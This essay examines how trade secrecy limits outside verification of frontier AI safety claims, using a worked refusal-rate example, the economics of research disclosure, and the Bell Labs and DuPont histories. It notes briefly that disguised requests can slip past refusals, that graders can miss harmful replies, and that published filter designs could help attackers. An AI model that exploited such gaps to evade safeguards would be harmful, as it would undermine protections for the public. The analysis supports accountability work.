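# How Trade Secrecy Changes the Checking of Frontier AI Safety Claims

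## What did publication let outsiders check?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and people often call such companies labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the group changes as the technology advances.

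A safety claim is a developer's statement about how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. For example, a developer might claim that a model gives a novice no serious help towards a weapon, or that a filter blocks nearly all requests for such help. Many of these claims appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also write a risk report, a longer argument, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose. Sometimes they publish only a shortened version. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims.

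Developers once published much of how they built and tested their systems, but they now withhold much of it as trade secrets. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers almost any form of business, scientific or technical information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Directive 2016/943 similarly covers information that is not generally known or readily accessible to the people who normally deal with it, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its lawful holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A set of test questions, a grading method or the design of a filter could meet either definition.

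To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention publicly. A trade secret needs no registration, but it lasts only as long as the information stays secret, so publishing the information ends the protection permanently. Neither patent law nor trade secret law stops a rival or a researcher from working out the same thing independently. Both let people study a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a contract forbids it.

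### The jobs of publication

Publishing research exposes the method to criticism, lets other people repeat the work, lets them build on the result, and leaves a dated record that they can hold the author to.

Criticism is the easiest kind of check, because a reader who has the paper and knows the field's norms can object to a method without repeating the work or getting the author's cooperation. When OpenAI announced new mathematical results in the summer of 2026, experts accused it of research misconduct, Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). One critic argued that the company should meet the same academic standards as other researchers. OpenAI replied that it would make small updates to the paper.

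In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) call an experiment reproducible when independent investigators can reach the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original investigators shared. They used language models to search 56,800 AI conference papers for seven kinds of documentation: code, data, the split between training and test data, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), hardware, software and experimental setup. Having all seven doesn't guarantee that an experiment can be reproduced, but each gap makes reproduction harder. Without code or pseudocode, the steps of the algorithm are ambiguous. If the data is missing, an independent team has to spend time and computing power finding a comparable set. If the hardware and software details are missing, the team may run the experiment on a different setup, which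 can reverse a close result.

How much sharing code helps in practice is uncertain. Coakley and colleagues rely on an earlier replication study in which investigators reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, and 5 of 15 that shared data alone. The gap is large, but the samples are so small that the 95% ranges overlap, running from roughly 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%. Shared code also doesn't always run. Another team managed to run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that supplied it. Still, the replication study's result points in the expected direction, and sharing has become more common. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. A system card that gives a score but shares neither the code nor the questions would belong in that 4%.

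A case from October 2026 illustrates the other two jobs, building on a result and keeping a record of it. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, on 372 unsolved mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

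金融界 quotes an OpenAI spokesperson welcoming mathematicians' scrutiny but does not credit anyone with finding the sign error. An outside reader may have found it, or OpenAI may have caught it in a check it was running anyway, so the case is poor evidence that outsiders catch mistakes within a day. It is better evidence that publication makes a record hard to change quietly, since OpenAI had put its name to dated manuscripts that anyone could copy. The papers also stated what they depended on, so a reader could trace the wrong sign to the two other results that failed because of it. The same kind of tracing will matter for another proof in the release, about which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that this proof rests on two further new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote.

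None of this went through peer review, in which a journal or conference has a few specialists read a manuscript before accepting it. Reviewers judge whether the work is new, clearly written and apparently sound. They rarely rerun the experiment or see the raw data, so acceptance means that a few careful readers found no fatal objection. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a paper reporting that ChatGPT had large positive effects on students' performance. Other writers cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over doubts about its reliability, as Computing reported in *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Peer review doesn't make correction quicker either. Science Chronicle (2025), a science news site, described a study of retracted COVID-19 papers in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints (papers posted without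 waiting for review) and 139 days for peer-reviewed articles. Those medians cover only retracted papers, and withdrawing a preprint is simpler than retracting an article, so they measure the speed of retraction, not how many errors go uncaught.

### A refusal rate of 99%

Outsiders can check the proofs in the October release much more easily than they can check OpenAI's statements about the model that wrote them. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model, because the evidence is in the proof itself. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model produced them. Nearly all safety claims are also about a system and how it behaves, and outsiders can't see the evidence unless the company releases it.

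Take an invented example: "the model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons." To test it, a reader would need:

- the questions
- how the developer selected them
- the grader, meaning the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a refusal
- the version of the model
- the safeguards that the developer had switched on
- the number of attempts at each question

Suppose the developer leaves out the questions, and even how many there were. If there were 100 and the model answered one, the 95% range for the underlying failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. If there were 1,000 and it answered ten, the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The headline is 99% either way. A biologist who cannot read the questions also cannot tell whether they touch the hard steps of making a weapon or only mention frightening words. (There are decent reasons to keep such questions private.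 Some are hazardous in themselves, and a developer can train a model to do well on questions it has seen.)

The choice of test requests can distort a refusal rate more than the sample size does. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests are blunt and the model refuses them all, while the other 100 are disguised as coursework or vaccine research and the model refuses 90. The overall refusal rate is 99%, but the rate is 90% for disguised requests, the kind that the people worth worrying about will make. If half the requests had been blunt and half disguised, the same model would have had an overall rate of 95%.

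Publishing the model's replies also let outsiders check the grader. A program that looks for apologies will score a reply as a refusal even if the model apologizes and then gives the recipe. If 3% of the 990 supposed refusals contain real help, the true count of failures is about 40 instead of ten. A reader who has the replies can look for these errors by regrading a sample in an afternoon, but can't detect them from the percentage alone.

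A reported refusal rate depends on which safeguards were in place during the test. Developers often add a separate filter that screens a model's requests and replies. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests on its own and the filter stops 95% of the rest, the failure rate is 5% of 20%, or 1%, and the developer can truthfully report 99% for the whole product. The rate is still 80% for anyone who uses the model without the filter, such as an employee with an internal copy or a thief who has stolen the model. Readers cannot tell which users the claim covers unless they know whether the developer tested the model with the filter.

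The version matters because companies keep changing their products. The developer may have tested an earlier version than the one it released, or changed the model a week after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to let it lapse when those conditions change.

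Finally, a single-attempt figure doesn't show how likely a persistent user is to get an answer. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in *k* tries is 1 − 0.99^*k*, or about 10% for ten tries and 63% for a hundred. Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption. If the model always answers the same ten questions and always refuses the other 990, asking again changes nothing, and the figure stays at 1%. For a user who asks a hundred times, the true figure is somewhere between 1% and 63%. Rewording the request after each refusal could raise it further.

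Readers also need to know how many times a developer ran the whole test, because one that ran five versions and reported only the best would be giving a true but misleading number. The mathematics release shows how much a success rate can change when readers know the denominator. OpenAI reported results on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues divided that by the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted and got a rate of about 9%, whereas an earlier announcement had given 45%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved, which puts the rate for complete solutions below 6%. The result is still remarkable, but readers can choose which of these rates matters to them only because OpenAI published the underlying counts.

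All of these examples can occur without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues find that public information about frontier models rarely gives a test's precise conditions, or lets readers tell whether its conclusions generalise and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. These problems cover most of the list above.

### Three things "verification" can mean

When developers or evaluators say a safety claim has been verified, they may mean any of three checks, and a claim can pass one but fail the next.

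One check is whether the reported number is true. Someone with the logs can recount the refusals, and someone with the questions, the grader and the right version of the model can rerun the test. This check doesn't cover the quality of the test, so a developer could pass it with a worthless one.

*Does the test measure danger?* A refusal test measures the model's behaviour, while danger depends on what a malicious person could do with the model's help. A model might refuse every blunt request and still walk a patient user through the same steps if they ask a series of innocent-sounding laboratory questions. It might also answer a request with only what a library book contains, in which case the failure to refuse hardly matters. To check this, outsiders need the questions, some of the replies and people who know the biology, and rerunning the test would not help. Because a company's test may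 not measure danger, auditors should be free to set their own metrics and criteria, as Brundage and colleagues want, instead of validating the ones the company has picked.

The same split appears in mathematics. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The certificate shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to read that statement and judge whether it matches the problem mathematicians had been asking about. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this across the results. For one of the most important results, on the zeta function that governs the spacing of prime numbers, they saw little room for trickery because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of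 the function. Somebody outside OpenAI had already replicated the check. Outsiders can't inspect a secret set of biology questions in this way.

Outsiders can often check whether a safety conclusion follows from the evidence without any access to the model, provided the developer has written down the premises and has not redacted a crucial one. Even if the 99% refusal rate is accurate and the test questions are good, a developer needs further premises to conclude that the model is safe to release: how many people will try to misuse it, how much one answer adds to what they could find elsewhere, and what other obstacles remain between getting an answer and building a weapon. If malicious users send 10,000 such questions in a year, a 1% failure rate means 100 answers. Whether the world can tolerate 100 depends on those premises, which a refusal test doesn't establish.

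## Why do companies publish research, and why do they stop?

A developer that gives outsiders its test questions, grader and filter design also gives them to its rivals. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1950s, when the research concerned metals, chemicals and transistors. They define appropriability as how much of the profit from its discoveries a firm can capture rather than lose to imitators. A spillover is the benefit that others, including rivals, get from a firm's research without paying for it.

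### Knowledge is hard to sell

The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that firms turn down basic research that would be worthwhile for society because they compare its cost with only their own share of the benefit. Nobody can predict where a basic finding will prove useful, and it may well be in an industry where the firm that paid for the research sells nothing.

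Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect private firms to do too little research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A firm captures only part of the value of what it finds. Information costs very little to pass on, so any price above that cost shuts out some people who could have used it.

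A firm may do research only if it can keep the result secret, but secrecy can waste most of the research's value. Suppose, hypothetically, that a study costs a firm 10 and is worth 30 if everyone can use the result, with 8 of the 30 going to the firm. The firm would lose 2, so it won't do the study. If the firm can keep the result secret, the study is worth 12 to the firm and nothing to anyone else. The firm then does the study, and society gains 2 instead of the 20 it would have gained if the result were public.

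Arrow's example is a metal that turns out to resist high heat. To reward the discoverer fully, the law would have to collect a fee from everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from those tests. No patent system attempts this. Basic research suffers most because its only use is in other research. Arrow concluded that it is likely to have commercial value for a firm only if the firm can stop others from using it, which slows everyone else's research.

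In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of the early work but admitted one mistake. He had assumed the law did not allow patents on the findings of basic research, but by 2006 firms held patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. He still thought such patents were bad for progress, because progress depends on many people trying competing ideas and a patent holder can decide who gets to try. A company that keeps a finding secret has a similar power until someone else works it out.

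Knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. This is known as Arrow's information paradox. For example, a developer might find a training method that halves the rate at which a model helps with weapons, and offer it to a rival for $50 million. The rival would ask how it works, but an explanation detailed enough to judge the method would probably also let the rival copy it.

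Arrow noted that the paradox goes away if the seller keeps enforceable rights over the use of the information. Those rights are always incomplete, because using the information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A buyer who can't look first may judge it by what similar information has been worth in the past. Readers of a safety claim are in much the same position when the developer withholds the evidence. They can judge the claim by the company's record or by how similar claims have usually turned out, but not on its merits.

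Knowledge spillovers can encourage research as well as discourage it. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) describe an argument by the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal that a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only if it does research of its own. On this view, firms do research partly to be able to use other people's findings, so spillovers can lead them to do more of it. But the argument doesn't give a firm any reason to let competitors learn what it knows.

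### Two ways of rewarding a discovery

University scientists publish the kind of knowledge that companies keep secret. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, attribute the difference to institutions and rewards. In open science, scientists earn reputation by being first to a discovery. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, explain that this rule of priority makes scientists race each other and also gets them to disclose, because a discovery that nobody else has heard of earns no credit. In what they call Technology, people earn the profits from a discovery, and disclosing it means sharing those profits with more people.

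This scheme separates Science from Technology by whether findings are disclosed, regardless of the subject matter or who pays. A government weapons laboratory that keeps its findings secret therefore belongs to Technology, while a corporate laboratory that publishes everything is doing Science.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues add that disclosure lets other scientists screen findings, so the ones that survive contain less error. A company that wants profit has less need of this screening because it cares about whether the discovery earns money. For most industrial research, that is a tolerable substitute. If a new way of making steel doesn't work, the steel comes out badly and the firm soon knows. Safety claims lack this check, because a filter that stops 80% of dangerous requests will sell about as well as one that stops 99%, at least until someone does serious harm with an answer that got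 through.

Open science also has faults. Scientists hold back partial results for fear that a rival will use them to reach the bigger prize first, and Dasgupta and David find that the race to be first wastes resources in many other ways. They still judge that open science builds up reliable knowledge rather well, but conclude that no economic force automatically keeps it in a good balance with commercial research.

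The two systems meet inside companies, because companies recruit researchers whom universities have trained to want credit. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) model the resulting bargain between a firm and a scientist with a "taste for science". The scientist wants to publish, but publication can reduce the firm's advantage over competitors.

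Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) tested whether scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for permission to publish. He surveyed young biologists who had received more than one job offer. He compared the offers each person received, because better scientists may get both higher salaries and more freedom, which would hide any trade-off. Employers who let their scientists publish offered less money. A company that withdraws permission to publish should therefore expect to lose people unless it raises salaries, which a company with enough money can do.

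### What protects the profits

In the early 1980s four economists asked the people who ran industrial laboratories how firms in their industries kept the gains from new technology. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, had 650 replies covering 130 lines of business in American manufacturing. Each manager rated the methods from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The averages from Levin and colleagues were:

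| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time over rivals | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Patents protected inventions poorly in almost every industry outside chemicals and drugs. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical but struggles to tell whether parts of two complex machines do the same job. Secrecy protected processes better than patents did, because a firm can more easily hide what happens inside its factory. It was less effective than patents for products, because a firm wants customers to see and buy its new product, and competitors can then buy it too.

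Standard errors were about 0.06, so sampling noise doesn't explain these gaps. But managers may have used the scale differently, with one giving a 5 where another would give a 4. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, which include most start-ups.

A frontier model's training method, filter and test suite look more like factory processes than like products. When a developer rents out a model over the internet, customers see what it writes but never hold the model itself, so they can't take it apart to find out how the developer trained it. The comparison to factory processes is an analogy, because neither survey sample discussed here included software companies. If the analogy holds, secrecy should protect the training method, filter and test suite fairly well, and it should matter mostly as a way of preserving lead time. Levin and colleagues found that, for processes,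 the ratings for secrecy, lead time and learning-curve advantages tended to rise and fall together.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh repeated the survey in 1994 with a better design and reported the results in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They randomly sampled 3,240 laboratories belonging to American manufacturers and received 1,478 replies, or 54% of those eligible. They asked each laboratory what percentage of its innovations each method had effectively protected over the previous three years, rather than asking for a rating. Firms in most industries relied most on secrecy and lead time and least on patents. In most industries, secrecy had become much more important for products than in the earlier survey, though the size of the increase is uncertain because the two surveys asked different questions. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the percentage of innovations a method protects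 may differ from the percentage of value it protects. A method might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations, but that tenth might be worth nine-tenths of the total.

Firms usually combined several methods, and one that scored high in the 1980s, sales and service, seems to leave room for openness. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece argued that when imitation is easy, the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to bring the invention to market, such as factories, a sales force or a service network, and the inventor may get very little. EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner, lost its lead within a few years to competitors that included General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment. Cohen and colleagues interpreted their results as support for Teece, because lead time, sales and manufacturing capabilities were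 correlated in their data.

A company that owns those other assets has less to lose by sharing its ideas. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) finds roughly this pattern in developers' decisions about whether to let the public download their language models, which involve a similar trade-off to publishing papers. For-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely to release a model than others, but among for-profit developers, the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to do so than the rest. A company such as Meta could build the improved model into its existing products, while a start-up that sold only access to its model would be giving away its source of income.

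Habibi also found that the further a model was ahead of the best open model, the less likely its developer was to release it. Each additional 10 points of lead on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the likelihood of release. These are correlations from the period up to early 2024, but their direction is what one would expect from the surveys, since a company that is ahead has more lead time to lose.

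*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer, used patent citations to see who was drawing on a company's scientific papers. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. Habibi summarises the paper as arguing that this trade-off has contributed to the decline of research in American companies. So a company that expects rivals to benefit from its research may stop doing the research, not just refuse to publish it.

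### A rule for publishing

A simple rule puts these forces together. Let *R* be what a firm gains in recruitment and reputation by publishing a result, *s* the chance that rivals can use it, and *L* the profit the firm loses if they do. The firm publishes if

*R* > *s* × *L*

Suppose *R* = 4 and *L* = 20, in any unit of money. If rivals have a 10% chance of being able to use the result, the expected loss is 2, which is less than *R*, so the firm publishes. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 10 and the firm withholds the result. The firm switches from publishing to withholding at *s* = 4/20, or 0.2.

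A company can stop publishing a kind of result without changing its mind about the value of science. Suppose its market grows and *L* rises from 20 to 100. The threshold falls to 0.04, so the firm now withholds the result with a 10% chance of helping rivals, which it would once have published. *s* rises too as competitors hire people who understand the papers and buy the computing power to act on them. A firm with no serious competitor has little to fear from either change, which is part of the usual explanation for the openness of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly.

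A firm can avoid this problem by delaying publication. If the potential loss halves every six months as the field moves on, then at *s* = 0.5 the expected loss falls from 10 to 4 in about eight months, after which the firm can publish. But *R* may also shrink during the delay, because under the rule of priority, a rival who publishes the same thing in month seven gets most of the credit.

A company can also publish the result and keep the method secret. Suppose this reduces the gain in reputation from 4 to 3 and the chance of helping rivals from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected loss is then 2, so the company comes out 1 ahead, whereas publishing everything would have left it 6 behind. In the invented refusal test described earlier, the company would announce the 99% and withhold the questions, the grader and the filter. Commercial pressure alone can therefore lead companies to make bold safety claims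 with little public evidence, even when they have no bad result to hide. This strategy depends on readers giving the company credit for a result without its method, and economists' models of silence suggest reasons why they might not.

The rule leaves out everyone except the firm. When outsiders catch an error or build on a result, their gains don't enter the company's calculation, and some of the firm's loss is a gain to its customers, who pay less once rivals can compete. A result can easily be worth publishing for society and worth withholding for its owner. (The rule is also neater than any real decision. Nobody in a company can put a figure on *s*, and the researchers who would enjoy the reputation are rarely the people who answer for the lost sales.)

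### Does safety knowledge follow the same rule?

It might not, because a company can gain when its rivals use its safety research. After a serious accident with one company's model, governments may restrict all such models, and customers may not trouble to distinguish between developers. Call the benefit to a firm of having safer rivals *B*. The firm now publishes if

*R* > *s* × (*L* − *B*)

With *R* = 4, *L* = 20 and *s* = 0.5, the firm that previously withheld its research will publish once *B* exceeds 12. If *B* is larger than *L*, the firm does better the more its rivals copy.

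Reputation is another reason to publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect that a better reputation for safe development will help companies attract talented staff and customers. They collected 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. These competitors made a good deal of research freely available, but the count doesn't show how readily they share, because nobody outside the companies knows how many more papers they could have written.

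*B* may not be large in practice. Every developer gains if accidents become rarer, but only the one that publishes bears *L*, so each would prefer that another did the sharing. Rivals may also ignore what they read. Findings also differ in how they affect a company's reputation for safety. A new technique for making models honest reflects well on the company that invented it, while evidence that its own model deceives users may embarrass it. *R* can be negative for the second kind of finding, and under the original rule the company should then withhold the result even if rivals could not use it.

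Much safety research also helps companies make better products, which raises *L*. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models far more helpful and so more commercially valuable. Delaney and colleagues list this overlap among the reasons companies might keep safety work from competitors, along with national security, the risk of instructing attackers, and the effort of writing a paper.

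Work on improving human feedback, where safety and commercial usefulness overlap about as much as they ever do, made up 31 of the 80 papers Delaney and colleagues counted, more than any other category. This does not rule out that companies withhold commercially useful research, because the count covers only published papers. If companies did 200 projects on human feedback and published 31, while doing two on safety by design and publishing both, the totals for those categories would be the same. The figures do suggest that companies put effort into safety work that is also commercially useful. Delaney and colleagues found just one paper on building deliberately misaligned models to study, two on safety by design and none on risks from interactions between AI systems, and they expected commercial incentives to do little to encourage work in any of these three areas.

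Everybody in the self-driving car industry agrees that safety matters, yet companies rarely share records of crashes and near misses, which would help all of them make their cars safer. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of such companies who worked with this data. One barrier to sharing was that the data is expensive to prepare and contains much of what a company has learned about driving safely, so even sharing it between teams could become political. Another was that the employees regarded knowledge about safety as private and as a competitive edge for their company.

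Twelve interviews can't show how common that view is, and employees who handle the data don't necessarily decide what happens to it. Still, if a shared fear of accidents were enough to make companies share their data, one would expect the opposite view, because self-driving companies had every reason to know that one firm's crash can frighten the public away from all of them.

The comparison only partly applies to AI models. A self-driving car's passenger is the first to suffer if it crashes, and a company may have to satisfy a regulator before it can put cars on the road, so knowing how to drive safely is nearly the whole product. Similarly, a business that rents a language model wants one that won't leak its data or delete its files, so a developer that knows how to prevent this has something to sell. Catastrophic risks are different because customers can't escape them by switching supplier.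 If a model helps someone start an epidemic, other developers' customers are in as much danger as its own developer's. Research on such risks is therefore less of a selling point, which gives a company less commercial reason to keep the research secret but also less commercial reason to do it.

Some of the most useful evidence for checking a safety claim is both commercially sensitive and a security risk to publish. The design of a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons could help competitors build their own, and could also help attackers get past it. A developer that withholds the design can truthfully cite the security risk while also keeping its advantage over competitors.

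## What happened when earlier corporate laboratories opened or closed?

In the early 1950s Bell Labs taught dozens of other companies to make transistors, the small switches and amplifiers its scientists had invented in 1947. Almost every electronic device now depends on transistors. This is a famous case of a corporate laboratory sharing valuable knowledge, but Bell had reasons to share that few companies have.

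### The transistor symposia

Bell Labs belonged to the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T. AT&T had 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of short-distance ones, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). In January 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment.

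Bell shared its transistor technology in stages. In September 1951 it held a five-day symposium for nearly 300 guests, and it asked the military services to nominate people from their own ranks and their contractors, according to Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951). An engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell kept its processing secrets for companies that licensed its patents. In April 1952, more than 100 people from those companies attended a nine-day symposium and toured the Western Electric factory that made transistors. Computer History Museum's *1952* adds that engineers called the published proceedings "Ma Bell's Cookbook". A licence cost $25,000, which Bell credited against future royalties, though accounts differ on whether companies paid before or after the 1952 symposium.

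The guests in 1951 learned what a transistor did, but only the licensees in 1952 learned enough to make one and so check Bell's account of the manufacturing process. The licensees risked their own money in doing so, because a company that followed bad instructions would end up with transistors that didn't work.

Nagler and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on the work. They matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had as many citations before 1952. After the symposium, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 60% to 210%. Companies that had attended increased their follow-on work the most relative to their usual patenting, but companies that had not attended accounted for most of the total. However, hardly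 any other patent of the period resembles the transistor's, and some of these inventions might have come later anyway. Citations also don't count people who found mistakes in Bell's work.

Bell's motives were mixed. Nagler and colleagues report that its managers didn't want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices during the lawsuit. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly, and expected other laboratories to improve the transistor. Bell could be this generous because the profit it stood to lose to rivals, *L* in the publishing rule, was small. Western Electric sold to Bell's own telephone companies, so a rival with a better transistor couldn't take those customers away.

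### Free patents and a closed network

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties and barred it from any business other than telecommunications. This freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). The royalty-free licences were open to every company except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to swap licences with Bell.

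The settlement was lenient. The Defense Department had lobbied to keep Bell intact because the military relied on its research, and the Attorney General had invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T itself included compulsory licensing in the list it submitted in 1954. Its shares rose about 11% more in early 1954 than market movements would explain, with a jump in the month when the Attorney General met Bell's management.

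Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 similar patents from other owners. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Over the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17% more, or roughly 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by about 6%.

None of the increase was in telecommunications, the market that the lawsuit was about. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also finds a lasting rise in innovation only outside that sector. After 1956, manufacturers could use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so other manufacturers had little reason to invent a better one.

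An outside evaluator can get stuck in the same way if a developer publishes the questions and the grader for a safety test but gives nobody access to the model without its filter. The evaluator then knows how to run the test but lacks the model to run it on. For the transistor itself, by contrast, the licences of 1952 had already given outsiders access, and Nagler and colleagues found that cutting the licence price to zero in 1956 had little further effect.

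The government broke up the Bell System in 1984, which let the newly independent local telephone companies buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* estimates that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19%, driven by companies with no connection to Bell. Bell Labs filed about 100 fewer patents a year, according to ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), but the number of top inventions from Bell's successors didn't fall. Patents are a poor measure of what happened to the basic science Bell Labs was famous for, such as radio astronomy and information theory.

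### DuPont before and after nylon

DuPont, the chemical company, paid for open-ended research even though it had no telephone network to protect it. In late 1926 Charles Stine, who ran its chemical department, persuaded the executive committee to support fundamental research. The Science History Institute's *Synthetic Threads* puts the allocation at $250,000. Keifer (2000), in *The Establishment of Modern Polymer Science By Wallace H. Carothers*, lists Stine's arguments that the work would bring prestige, make it easier to recruit scientists, strengthen ties with universities and perhaps produce something useful. Most of these benefits fall under *R* in the publishing rule.

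In 1927 Stine recruited Wallace Carothers, a young chemist at Harvard. Carothers hesitated until DuPont convinced him that he could work on whatever interested him. DuPont also offered him $6,000 a year, nearly double his Harvard salary, so he didn't have to accept a lower salary in exchange for research freedom, as the biologists in Stern's survey did.

Chemists disagreed about whether polymers such as rubber and cellulose were clumps of small molecules or long chains held together by ordinary chemical bonds. To address this question, Carothers built such chains step by step using well-known reactions. He published the work, so other chemists could repeat it. In 1936 he became the first organic chemist from industry elected to the National Academy of Sciences, a kind of recognition that industrial scientists don't get for work their employers keep secret.

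The freedom had begun to shrink well before nylon. Elmer Bolton, who took over the chemical department in 1930, wanted research to aim at clearly defined applications. That year the group made a synthetic rubber and the first synthetic fibres. When Carothers lost interest in the fibres for a while, Bolton remained convinced that a usable fibre was possible. The group made nylon on 28 February 1935, and DuPont chose it for full-scale production that July but did not announce it publicly until October 1938. By then, more than 230 chemists and engineers had worked on it, at a cost of $27 million.

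DuPont's three and a half years of secrecy about nylon did little harm to outside checking. Nobody outside the company had to rely on a claim about nylon before it went on sale, and anyone who bought the stockings could see whether they tore. Customers couldn't check the polymer science by wearing stockings, but Carothers had published it.

DuPont's managers had trouble judging research even with full access to it. A new plant needed a projected return of 15%, but in 1934 the executives decided not to apply any such formula to fundamental research because they thought no formula could capture its benefits. They judged each project on its merits instead. Hounshell (1998), in *Measuring the Return on Investment in R&D*, argues that this worked as long as the executives understood the science. Later executives didn't, and they turned to financial projections, which he thinks encourage people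 to manipulate the numbers. A government or an auditor with all of a developer's files could fail in the same way if it had nobody who could tell a good experiment from a bad one.

According to Hounshell, DuPont drew too simple a lesson from nylon's success, spending heavily on fundamental science after the Second World War and neglecting the engineering and marketing that had made nylon profitable. Returns diminished, and an expensive attempt in the 1960s to launch new businesses forced DuPont to borrow money for the first time.

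### The retreat from corporate science

Many other large companies later cut back. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) found that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006.

A fall in the number of papers could mean that companies did less science, or that they did as much but published less of it. Arora and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that the value attributable to a company's scientific research fell over the period while the value of its patents held steady, and they think changes in publication practices are unlikely to be the main cause. Company patents went on citing scientific papers at the same rate, so science was still useful to companies even though they were less willing to produce it.

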